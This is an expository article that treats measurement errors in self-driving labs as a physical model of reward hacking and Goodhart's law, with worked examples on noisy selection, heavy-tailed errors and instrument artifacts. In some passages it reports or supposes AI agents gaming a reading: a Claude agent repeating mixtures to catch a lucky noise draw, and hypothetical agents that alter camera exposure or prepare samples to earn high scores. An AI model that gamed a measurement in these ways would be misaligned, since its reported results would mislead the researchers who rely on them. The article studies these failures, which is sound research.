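# Measurement exploitation in self-driving labs as a physical model of reward hacking

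## How a self-driving lab works, and where a reading parts from the property it measures

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with an algorithm that picks the next experiment from earlier results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot that screened compounds for early-stage drug discovery, and lists later uses in chemical synthesis, catalysts, materials and protein engineering. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes self-driving labs from high-throughput experimentation, where machines also work quickly but people have often designed the whole series of experiments beforehand.

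The algorithm in a self-driving lab has no direct access to the material. It receives a number from an instrument and searches for conditions that improve that number. The number can sometimes improve when the material does not, and the algorithm cannot detect the difference. AI researchers call a closely related problem reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers intended. In the laboratory version, people can take the instrument apart and measure the material again by other means. Studying it could help explain what happens when any imperfect score is optimized.

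### One cycle, with dyes and a camera

Colour matching is a common practice problem for self-driving labs because it is cheap and harmless but has the main parts of a real campaign. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory that mixes cyan, magenta, yellow and black dye in the small wells of a plastic plate to try to match a target colour.

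The algorithm proposes a recipe, which is a volume for each dye. A robot arm carries the plate to a pipetting machine, which dispenses and mixes the dyes. The arm then returns the plate to a webcam with a ring light, and the webcam photographs it. Software finds a printed marker at a known distance from the plate and uses it to estimate where the plate lies in the image. It then looks for circles, since the wells are round. The circle detector misses some wells, so the software fits a grid to the circles it did find and uses the grid to predict the centre of every well. It takes the colour at each centre and scores the recipe by the distance between that colour and the target. The algorithm adds the result to its record and proposes another recipe.

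With one sample per cycle, the longest run mixed 128 colours in 8 hours and 12 minutes without human intervention. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, grade laboratories by how much of the loop still depends on a person. In their lowest grade, a scientist carries the data by hand between the equipment and the algorithm and can throw out bad results on the way, whereas a closed loop has no one to do this.

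### True value, reading and error

Let V be the true value of the property the experimenters want, and M the reading, which the loop optimizes. The error is M − V. In colour matching, a smaller distance from the target is better, so V and M are the negatives of the true and measured distances, and higher means better throughout. Suppose the liquid from one recipe is 12 units from the target colour, but the camera and its software measure 7. Then V = −12, M = −7 and the error is +5. This recipe will outrank another whose true and measured distances are both 10, although its colour is a worse match.

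Metrology, the science of measurement, uses a definition of the same form. In its vocabulary, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines *measurement error* as a measured value minus a reference value, and warns against confusing it with production error. Both errors matter in a self-driving lab because the algorithm compares recipes, and a badly made sample misleads it about a recipe just as a bad measurement does.

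Error can therefore enter through the sample, the instrument or the analysis software. If a pipette delivers too little dye, an accurate camera reports the colour of the wrong liquid. A webcam can also respond to glare or to a change in the room light. If the software's grid sat slightly off the wells, it would pick up colours from their edges, and the optimizer would receive those colours in the same format as any others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, add that instruments drift and that reagents vary from lot to lot.

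A second dye laboratory had an instrument error that repairing the equipment's moving parts would not fix. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water. Instead of a camera, they used a plate reader, which measures absorbance, or how much light of a given wavelength the liquid blocks. The reader had filters for only 400, 600 and 700 nanometres, and two mixtures can match at all three wavelengths but differ at others. Such pairs are called metamers. For one of the three targets, two different optimizers each found a mixture that matched the target within the reader's stated accuracy, but the two mixtures were visibly different colours, so at most one could have been the target's colour. Qin and colleagues knew of this limit and defined the task by the three wavelengths, so both searches succeeded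 by that objective. If the goal had been to match the colour, at least one of the mixtures would have had a high M and a poorer V.

For a search, it matters less where an error comes from than whether it comes back. Random error varies unpredictably from one repeat to the next, and JCGM notes the usual assumption that it averages to zero. Systematic error, in JCGM's definition, stays constant over repeats or varies in a predictable way. For a recipe x, the reading is then

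M(x) = V(x) + b(x) + ε,

where b(x) is the part that recurs whenever someone makes that recipe and ε is a fresh random draw. Averaging n independent repeats divides the standard deviation of ε by √n and leaves b(x) exactly where it was. (Independence takes some care: Volk and Abolhasani advise running a random experiment before each repeat, because repeats made back to back can give a biased estimate of the spread.) Random error mostly makes a search slower and less sure. When Volk and Abolhasani added growing amounts of noise to a simulated search over six variables, the optimizer's best results got worse. Recurring error can send the search somewhere else altogether.

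If the error b(x) is the same for every recipe, it does not change which recipe scores best, because adding a constant to all the scores leaves their order unchanged. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), an offline study of a microfluidics loop, tested a related case by multiplying every measurement by 1.2 or 0.8 and expressing the target on the same distorted scale. Loops that kept measuring and updating still reached the target in about three to five measurements on average, because the target was distorted in the same way as the measurements. Similarly, Qin and colleagues' reader measured the target mixtures as well as the candidates, so a constant fault in the reader would largely cancel. The Argonne target, however, was fixed at 120 for red, green and blue, so a webcam with a slight, constant blue cast would lead the search to a liquid that is slightly too yellow.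 A constant instrument error can therefore still favour some recipes over others once the software turns the readings into scores.

An artifact is a reproducible condition under which the reading is high for a reason other than the true value. Measurement exploitation is a search settling on an artifact because the artifact scores well, and the term does not imply intent. Detecting it requires a withheld reference, which is an independent measurement of V kept from the optimizer. *OPERA* (2026), which put language-model agents in charge of optical experiments, used a dense reference scan of the specimen that never entered the decision loop.

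### How the optimizer chooses

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far. For any untried recipe the model gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. A separate rule then picks the next recipe. One common rule, expected improvement, computes for each recipe the average of

max(0, f(x) − f_best),

where f(x) is the model's uncertain forecast and f_best is the best score so far. Forecasts that fall short of the best count as zero. A recipe can thus rank highly because its predicted score is high, or because the uncertainty is wide enough to leave a good chance of a high score. Qin and colleagues started their Bayesian runs with 12 random mixtures and let a version of this rule choose the other 36.

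A genetic algorithm doesn't use a model. The one at Argonne carries the best recipe of each batch into the next. It makes a third of the new batch by averaging random pairs of earlier recipes, makes another third by randomly shifting the proportions of earlier ones, and makes the rest from scratch. Ginsburg and colleagues also tried Bayesian optimization and saw no systematic improvement.

The newest kind of optimizer is a language-model agent, a program in which a model such as Claude reads the past results, reasons in text, runs code and proposes the next experiment. Qin and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the dye problem with the variables labelled only x and y, so it could not draw on knowledge of colour. In every campaign it first tried equal volumes of the four liquids, then each liquid alone, and then wrote code to fit straight lines and various saturating curves. It came within the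 reader's accuracy of the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization took 21 and 34 mixtures on the first two targets and did not reach the third within its 48. Qin and colleagues ran one campaign per method and target, and they say a firmer conclusion may need more experiments.

All three kinds of optimizer work from M alone, but they can differ in what they are free to change. In the dye laboratory, the agent could set only four volumes. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) writes the experimental protocol and launches the campaign, so far in simulated laboratories. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes agents that develop and debug protocols using real dye and water. In one case, the agent noticed an unexpected result and reported a hypothesis, and the human operator then found the actual cause. An agent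 with this much freedom may catch errors that a fixed routine would miss, but it also has more ways to change M without changing V.

### Reward hacking and the four forms of Goodhart's law

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the true objective, which developers want but cannot observe, from the proxy reward, which training optimizes in its place. In the self-driving lab, V is the true objective and M is the proxy. The survey's definition of reward hacking covers only cases where optimization raises the proxy and degrades the true objective. The broader definition given earlier also covers cases where the score rises and the true value stays the same.

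Goodhart's law underlies both. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. The familiar version, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits to Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is merely useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. The law can apply even when the optimizer has no bad intentions. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), in its summary of the alignment literature, treats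 the gap as a property of the proxy, one that widens as optimization pressure grows.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, of which regressional failure needs only noise. In their model the measure equals the goal plus a random term, so a search that selects high readings selects partly for lucky draws, and the winner's true value tends to fall short of its reading. In the dye laboratory, once the Claude agent had concluded that the remaining error was noise, it repeated near-identical mixtures in the hope of a favourable draw. For the third target it ran simulations to plan these repeats, without success. A luckier reading would have meant a better score for the same liquid. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no imperfect measure can escape this effect, while *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents,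 calls it the easiest of the four to overcome. The two positions are compatible because, although the overstatement is always there, someone who knows the size of the noise can estimate the overstatement and discount the winning reading accordingly.

Extremal failure occurs when the search reaches conditions where the usual link between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it was built for. In the dye laboratory, the agent's first straight-line model for the third target failed because the absorbance at 400 nanometres saturated, so it stopped rising in proportion to the amount of dye. A loop set to make the strongest possible dye would go directly to that range, where wells of quite different strength give nearly the same reading. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal failure to extrapolation and regressional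 failure to interpolation, and considers the extremal kind harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

The metamers are harder to classify because nothing about them is extreme. They most resemble what Manheim and Garrabrant describe as an ignored additional cause, since colour depends on the whole visible spectrum and the reading depends on only three points of it. In their scheme, this kind of omission contributes to regressional or extremal failure, depending on how the missing part is distributed.

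In causal failure, someone changes the measure in a way that does not carry over to the goal, as when a teacher improves grades by altering them. In the laboratory, an optimizer that controlled the webcam's exposure could bring the photographed colour closer to the target without changing the liquid. The Argonne optimizer could not do this because it chose only volumes. A subtler form occurs in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which long answers tend to be good because they are informative. A system that learns to reward length will then get longer answers that are no better.

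Adversarial failure requires another agent with aims of its own. King remarks that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world does not set out to deceive the experimenter, and a dye or a plate reader cannot game anything. But a supplier who knew that the laboratory checked its dyes at only three wavelengths might sell it a cheaper dye that matched at those three. A language-model agent that prepared the samples and earned its own reward for high readings would be in much the same position as the supplier. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its own models as too weak for such strategies, but called it entirely plausible that later systems would manage them.

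## Choosing the best of many noisy readings

Regressional failure can occur even with a simple search and an instrument that has no systematic error. Suppose a laboratory makes a batch of candidates, measures each one once and keeps the one with the highest reading. Because there is no systematic error, b(x) is zero for every recipe and M = V + ε. The winner's reading will still tend to overstate its true value.

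### The true value behind a reading

The size of the overstatement depends on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between candidates. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s², and the noise follows an independent normal distribution with mean zero and variance e². The expected true value of a candidate that reads m is then

m · s²/(s² + e²).

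To see why, consider how a reading of m can come about. Any true value v will do, provided that the error supplies the rest, m − v. In a normal distribution, the logarithm of the probability falls with the square of the distance from the mean, divided by twice the variance. Each combination of v and m − v therefore carries a penalty of

v²/2s² + (m − v)²/2e²,

and the likeliest combination has the smallest penalty. Raising v slightly increases the first term at the rate v/s² and reduces the second at the rate (m − v)/e². The penalty is smallest where these rates are equal, which happens when v and m − v are in the ratio of s² to e². The true value then makes up s²/(s² + e²) of the reading. The penalty rises equally on both sides of this point, so the likeliest true value is also the average one.

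Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the candidates' average. If that average isn't zero, the formula applies to the reading's distance from it.

### The best of 10, 100 and 1,000

Let s = 1 and e = 0.5, so that the noise is half as large as the typical difference in true value. The shrinkage fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the readings have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 averages 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Multiplying these numbers by 1.12 gives the winner's expected reading, and multiplying that reading by 0.8 gives the winner's expected true value.

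| Candidates | Best reading | Its expected true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |

As a laboratory tests more candidates, the true value of its pick rises, but so does the overstatement, which roughly doubles between the first row and the last. Correcting for the overstatement shrinks every reading by the same proportion, so the order of the candidates doesn't change and the highest reading is still the best bet. Noise does make the choice somewhat worse, since a perfect instrument would have found a candidate worth 3.24 among the 1,000.

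*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this case to errors that vary with the true value. If the error and the true value have covariance c, the fraction for very high readings becomes (s² + c)/(s² + e² + 2c). In the example, a covariance of 0.3 lowers the fraction from 0.8 to 0.70, because error then contributes to the high readings of good candidates. A negative covariance, which is roughly what occurs when a detector responds less and less to stronger samples, raises the fraction and can push it above one.

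They also prove that, among candidates above a threshold, the correlation between reading and true value falls towards zero as the threshold rises. They call this benign because the true value still rises. In practice, the order of the few highest readings is weak evidence about which candidate is best, even when all of them are good.

### What repeated measurements buy, and what they cost

Averaging four independent readings of each candidate cuts e² from 0.25 to 0.0625 and raises the shrinkage fraction to 0.94. The best of 100 candidates then reads 2.58 and has an expected true value of 2.43. The overstatement drops from 0.56 to 0.15, and it shrinks toward zero as more readings are averaged.

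The price is that the laboratory now needs 400 readings instead of 100. If it can afford only 100, it can read 25 candidates four times each, and the winner's expected true value is 1.91. Reading 100 candidates once would have given 2.24. Repeating everything therefore makes the report more honest and the material worse, at least at this noise level. With e = 2 the comparison reverses, and the 25 repeated candidates give 1.39 against 1.12. The break-even point is where the noise is about as large as the real differences between candidates. (This treats a new candidate as no dearer than a second reading. New samples often cost more, which favours repeats.)

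Correcting only the reported value takes much less work. A fresh reading of the winner wasn't used to select it, so the new error averages zero. After a search over 100 candidates, a second reading of the winner averages 2.24, its true value. The laboratory has to use the new reading alone, because averaging it with the winning one keeps some of the error that selection favored. Repeating a measurement and keeping the best result, as the Claude agent tried to do in the dye laboratory, selects on noise again.

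An instrument can often take one longer measurement instead of several short ones. In *Measurements with Noise*, Slautin, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a Bayesian optimizer choose where and how long to measure. They used piezoresponse force microscopy, in which a fine conducting tip applies an alternating voltage to a crystal and the microscope records how far the surface moves. The voltage sweeps through a range of frequencies, and software estimates the movement by fitting a resonance curve to the recorded points. A longer sweep records more points, which makes the fit more precise.

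Slautin and colleagues model the noise in a measurement of duration t as

A₁/√t + A₀.

The first term follows the same square-root rule as averaging, so halving it requires measuring for four times as long. The second is a floor that measuring for longer cannot lower, which they attribute to sources such as thermal and readout noise. Averaging separate readings would reduce any part of the floor that varies independently between readings, but not a part that recurs each time, such as an artifact.

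An optimizer whose reward ignores measurement time will usually choose the longest measurement available. Slautin and colleagues therefore gave their optimizer a reward that falls with the square of the duration and in proportion to the noise. With the constants from their simulations, the reward peaks at a duration of about 2.5, where the noise is 1.36. Measuring four times as long would reduce the noise only to about 0.73. To learn the noise curve, the simulated campaigns took 30 readings at each point until the estimate of the best duration settled, then three at each point.

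On the real microscope, the optimizer mapped a 35-micrometre line across a crystal of lead titanate and could choose sweeps lasting from 0.1 to 2 seconds. It settled on 0.41 seconds after 11 steps. That was the best compromise under the weights the researchers had given to time and noise, and different weights would have led to a different duration. The aim was to map the whole line, not to find its highest point, so the experiment examines the trade-off between time and noise but doesn't test how far the reading at the apparent best point overstates its true value.

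Their statistical model corrects for lucky readings by adding the estimated noise to the uncertainty at each measured point. For a single point with reading m, prior variance s² and noise variance e², such a model predicts m · s²/(s² + e²), which is the shrinkage formula. Bayesian optimization with a good estimate of its noise therefore discounts high readings as it runs.

### When a few errors are enormous

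In the normal example, testing more candidates always improved the pick. Thomas and Kwa (2023) explain in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* why this depends on the shape of the noise. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 in 100 of the values beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. Extreme values are so rare that a very high reading most probably combines a fairly good candidate with a fairly large error. If the noise has heavier tails, the chance of an error falls much more slowly as its size increases. The most likely explanation for a very high reading can then be an enormous error, and the candidate may be quite ordinary.

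Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. They model selection as keeping only candidates whose reading is at least t, and ask what happens to their average true value as t grows. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The error is independent of the true value.
- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which means roughly that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
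- The true value has a much lighter tail than the error. For some p > 1, the probability that V exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ, becomes negligible beside the probability that the error exceeds t.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the selected candidates returns to the average of all candidates, so hard selection achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues also prove that, conversely, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit if the error is independent and its tail falls off faster than any exponential, and the true value has a finite mean and no upper limit.

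The effect appears at realistic sizes when an instrument occasionally spikes. Suppose that in the example above, one reading in 1,000 picks up a spike of at least 10, and that a quarter of these spikes are at least 20, a sixteenth are at least 40, and so on. A candidate with a spike then beats almost every candidate without one, whatever their true values, and if several candidates have spikes, the one with the largest spike usually wins.

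With 10 candidates, the spikes lower the expected true value of the pick only slightly, from 1.38 to 1.36. With 100, they lower it from 2.24 to 2.03. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one spike, and the expected true value falls to about 1.1. With 10,000, it is below 0.1, close to that of a candidate picked at random, while the winning reading averages more than 50.

This result depends on the spikes varying in size. If every spike added exactly 10, a search over 10,000 candidates would include about ten spiked ones, and the best of those would usually be picked. That pick would be about as good as the best of ten from a clean instrument, so the true value would rise, fall and rise again as the number of candidates grew. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that an imperfect score does not by itself determine the shape of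 the curve.

Averaging doesn't protect well against spikes. The mean of four readings reduces a spike of 40 to 10, which is still enough for the candidate to win, and four readings are four times as likely to include a spike. The median of three readings works better, because two of the three would have to contain spikes, which happens to about three candidates in a million. Measuring the winner again would also reveal a passing spike almost every time.

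A real detector has a maximum reading, so its errors cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded error as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. They looked for such tails in open-source reward models, which score a language model's answers, and found scores consistent with light tails. That is encouraging for those models but has little bearing on a microscope or a plate reader, whose errors have different causes.

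### Larger searches and rarer errors

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study the best-of-N procedure when true values have an upper limit and errors are independent of them. As N grows, the true value of the pick approaches that limit if the errors are normal. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off between the average true value and the limit. If the tails are heavier than that, it falls back to the average.

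They checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 candidates, using Student-t errors, whose degrees of freedom set how heavy the tails are. With the four heaviest tails, the pick's true value rose and then fell at every noise level tested. With the lightest, at 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall. They also prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the number of candidates, N, is around 1/δ. In the spike example this is about 1,000, so a pilot run of 50 would almost certainly show no problem.

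Gui and colleagues suggest checking which kind of tail a scorer has by scoring answers known to be wrong and plotting the logarithm of the fraction of scores above each level. A laboratory could do the same with several thousand readings of a blank sample. A curve that bends steadily downwards indicates light tails, a straight line indicates exponential tails, and a curve that flattens out is a warning sign of heavy tails. The plot includes only errors that occurred during the test, so it can miss rare ones.

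In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that best-of-n selection stays well controlled for a family of heavy-tailed scores in which the chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), with θ below one. The largest of n such errors grows like (log n)^(1/θ). For θ = ½, going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies that by nine, compared with about 1.7 for normal noise. This limits how inflated the reading can become, but it doesn't show that the chosen candidate has a high true value. Errors with such tails satisfy Kwa and colleagues' condition on the error, so the true value can fall back to the average while the reading rises at a controlled rate.

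### Noise that depends on the candidate

Readers of Thomas and Kwa's essay objected to the word "catastrophic", since a return to the average is no worse than not searching at all. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They added that independent errors cannot push the result below the average. A laboratory would lose the whole cost of the campaign, plus whatever it then spent developing an ordinary material it believed was exceptional.

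The more serious objection was to the assumption that noise is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues accept seems not to hold in practice. They give a counterexample in which the noise is normal and averages zero at every true value. True values have a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 for candidates within 1 of the average, and the other candidates have no noise. Very high readings then come almost entirely from candidates within that range, because a candidate outside it would need a true value as high as the reading, which is extremely unlikely. Kwa and colleagues conclude that hard selection returns the average, but this overstates the damage. Within the noisy range, a higher true value still makes a very high reading more likely, so the selected candidates approach a true value of 1. They improve no further because better candidates are measured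 without error. If the same noise had applied to every candidate, the true value of those selected would have kept rising.

Gui and colleagues show that choosing the best reading can give a worse result than average. When normal noise is largest for the worst candidates, a large enough search favours those candidates, and in several of their simulations the true value of the chosen candidate fell as the search grew. In one failing case the score still ranked pairs of candidates correctly about 83 per cent of the time, so a check of its general accuracy would have given little sign of the problem.

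Some laboratory measurements could behave this way. The efficiency of a light-emitting material, for instance, is the light it emits divided by the light it absorbs. When a sample absorbs almost nothing, a small error in the measured absorption can change the ratio enormously. If such samples also tend to be poor emitters, a search for the highest efficiency will increasingly select them. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a more extreme case, in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where the true value is smallest, and selecting ever higher readings drives the true value to its minimum.

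## When search reaches conditions where the instrument is wrong

Measuring the highest-scoring sample again exposes random error, but not an artifact that recurs in every reading. Laboratories usually check an instrument on ordinary samples because those are the ones they have. A search for the highest reading can then move outside the range of those samples and run into extremal failure, where the reading no longer tracks the property it is meant to measure.

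Manheim and Garrabrant divide this failure into two kinds. In model insufficiency, the rule that turns a measurement into a score was always an approximation, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that is nearly straight over the sampled range. In a change of regime, the rule was right over that range, but a different process takes over beyond some threshold. Very careful measurements of ordinary samples might reveal an insufficient model, because its small errors are already present in them, but they would not reveal a process that has yet to start.

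### Cloudy wells and hidden peaks

The plate reader in the dye laboratory records any light that doesn't reach the detector as absorbed, which works for a clear liquid. But if a mixture makes the dye clump into particles, the particles scatter light away from the detector and the absorbance reading goes up. A search for the strongest dye would then favour cloudy wells.

Cloudy samples can also give false readings in a search for bright fluorescent materials. The instrument shines light of one colour on the sample and measures the light that comes back at another. A filter blocks the first colour, but no filter blocks all of it, so some scattered light leaks through. A clear sample scatters so little that the leak hardly matters, but a cloudy one can scatter enough to look like a bright emitter.

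Chemists often measure yield by pushing the reaction mixture through a column, from which different compounds emerge at different times, and recording the size of the product's peak at a detector. If some conditions create a by-product that emerges at the same time as the product, its signal adds to the peak and the yield looks too high. The analysis software can also miss the product's peak and report a yield of zero for a recipe that may have worked. This false low can steer the search away from a good recipe for the rest of the campaign. Checking the highest-scoring recipe won't reveal the error, because the misread recipe scored zero.

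### One artifact in a thousand

In the earlier example, the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is now an artifact, with a reading of 6 and a true value of −1. Ordinary candidates almost never read as high as 6. The artifact's true value is below average because conditions that cause a false reading often spoil the material too, as when a dye clumps.

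If the search includes any artifact, an artifact wins. All n candidates are ordinary with probability 0.999ⁿ, so an artifact wins with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise the pick is the best of n ordinary candidates, with an expected true value of 1.38, 2.24 or 2.90 for 10, 100 or 1,000 candidates. For 100 candidates, the average over both cases is

0.905 × 2.24 + 0.095 × (−1) = 1.93.

| Candidates | Chance that an artifact wins | Average winning reading | Average true value of the pick |
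|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.76 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.13 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 6.00 | −1.00 |

The reading and the true value both rise as the search grows from 10 candidates to 100. Between 100 and 1,000 candidates, the reading rises by another 2 units while the true value falls by 1.5. Researchers who saw only the readings would think the larger search had gone very well.

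The true value of the pick peaks at about 100 candidates. There, one more candidate raises the expected true value of the best ordinary candidate by about 0.003. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an artifact, which would replace a pick worth 2.24 with one worth −1. That is a loss of 3.24, or about 0.003 on average per added candidate, which cancels the gain. Beyond this point the true value falls, because the gain from each extra candidate keeps shrinking while the risk does not.

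Checking the instrument in advance gives little protection. A small pilot run would probably miss the artifacts, just as it would miss the rare spikes, and a random validation set would need about 3,000 candidates to have a 95 per cent chance of including an artifact. If the artifacts occur only among unfamiliar recipes, a validation set drawn entirely from familiar ones will miss them however large it is.

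The true value rises at first only because the artifacts are rare. Wahi works through a system with five possible outputs, in which a random output is worth 0.31 on average. One score overrates the two rarest outputs, which are worth 0.4 and 0.1. Picking the highest-scoring of n draws raises the average true value to 0.68 at eight draws, and more draws then lower it towards 0.10. Another score overrates the most common output, which is worth nothing, and picking from just two draws lowers the average to 0.18. A laboratory would probably notice an artifact that common in a pilot run.

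Artifacts need not beat every ordinary candidate, either. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of right and wrong answers as two normal distributions. Suppose that right answers have the higher average, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w against σ_c. The best-scoring wrong answer then catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

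n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

Suppose readings from sound samples have a standard deviation of 1 and readings from faulty ones have a standard deviation of 1.5. The crossover comes at about 7 candidates if sound samples read 1 unit higher on average, and at about 3,000 if they read 2 units higher. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it suggests that a modest improvement in average accuracy can greatly delay the failure without removing it.

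### Telling noise from an artifact

Repeated readings barely help in the worked example. Even if the laboratory averaged away all the noise, the pick from 1,000 candidates would improve only from 0.43 to 0.56, because the instrument would still read 6 for the artifacts.

Repeating a measurement can also create false confidence, because the shrinkage formula accounts only for random noise. For a single reading of 6, the formula predicts a true value of 4.8. A second reading of 6 halves the variance of the noise in the average and raises the prediction to 5.3, although the artifact's true value is still −1.

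Exposing an artifact requires a measurement that works on a different physical principle. A second plate reader of the same model would repeat the first one's error on a cloudy well. A mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, can separate a by-product from the product even when both leave the column together, unless they have the same mass. Changing the colour of the incoming light is a quick test for a suspiciously bright fluorescent sample, because leaked light changes colour with it and true fluorescence mostly does not. The second method will have its own artifacts, but it can still reveal the first method's artifacts if the same conditions don't cause errors in both.

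A laboratory can repeat a measurement by reading the same sample again or by making a new one. The difference matters for errors that are both rare and random, such as an air bubble in a well. The bubble may still be there on a second reading, but it probably won't appear in a fresh sample of the same recipe.

| Source of the high reading | Same sample, read again | Fresh sample, same instrument | Different physical principle |
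|---|---|---|---|
| Detector noise | Falls | Falls | Low |
| Bubble in one sample | Often stays high | Falls | Low |
| Artifact | Stays high | Stays high | Low |
| Real improvement | Stays high | Stays high | High |

The search readings alone cannot distinguish rare random errors from artifacts. If the artifacts in the worked example had a true value of 0, the average, the picks from 100 and 1,000 candidates would be worth 2.03 and 1.07, almost the same as with the heavy-tailed spikes considered earlier. Measuring a fresh sample would distinguish the two, because only the artifact would recur.

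The table assumes that the search does not affect the instrument, which may not hold in causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that they alter the wind. A laboratory optimizer that controls the reaction temperature might similarly warm the detector and raise its reading. Repeating the whole recipe would warm the detector again, so the high reading would recur, as an artifact does. Another recipe might leave a film on the window through which the instrument measures every sample. Later readings would then be too high whatever the recipe, and the error would depend on the order of the experiments as well as on x.

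A sealed reference sample of known value helps with both problems. If its reading changes when the optimizer changes a setting, that setting affects the instrument. If its reading rises gradually over the campaign, the instrument has changed.

### When more optimization must eventually hurt

An imperfect reading sometimes leads to a decline, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when it does. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions. The paper represents each possible behaviour by how often the system takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible behaviours fill a solid with flat faces. Average reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so for any reward, the average rises fastest in one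 direction through the solid.

If the directions for the true reward and the proxy are less than 90 degrees apart, moving through the interior of the solid in the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the path meets a face. It can then keep raising the proxy only by sliding along that face, which may lower the true reward.

The same thing can happen in a laboratory with two pumps. One adds an amount x of an ingredient that improves the material. The other adds an amount y of something that harms the material but raises the reading. Each amount can go from 0 to 1, with

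V = x − y and M = x + y/2.

Starting from zero, the reading rises fastest if y increases half as fast as x. The first pump reaches its limit at x = 1 and y = 0.5, where M is 1.25 and V is 0.5. After that, only increasing y can raise the reading, and when the second pump reaches its limit, M is 1.5 and V is back to 0. Each unit of y adds 1.5 to the error throughout, so the instrument is no worse at the end than at the start. The true value falls because the search has used up the real improvement available to it. A rise and then a fall in true value therefore doesn't prove that the search has found an artifact.

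Karwowski and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated tasks, such as crossing a grid. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The rewards were randomly generated, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real instruments would cause a drop.

A drop is less likely when the angle between the two directions is small, but it can still happen. The same geometry applies to choosing among recipes if the coordinates are the probabilities of making each one. With 1,000 recipes, no noise, and one artifact like those in the worked example, the angle between V and M is only about 13 degrees, but the artifact still has the highest reading.

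Their stopping rule looks at how much proxy reward each step gains per unit of distance moved. The search stops before the first step whose rate falls below

sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector),

where θ is the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward, and the length counts only directions in which the solid extends. A lower rate means that the path has turned far enough from the proxy's direction for some reward within θ of it to be falling. With the two pumps, the vector for M is (1, ½), its length is 1.12, and the angle between M and V is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.06. The first stretch gains 1.12 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.5. The rule stops the search when the first pump reaches its limit, which is where V is highest.

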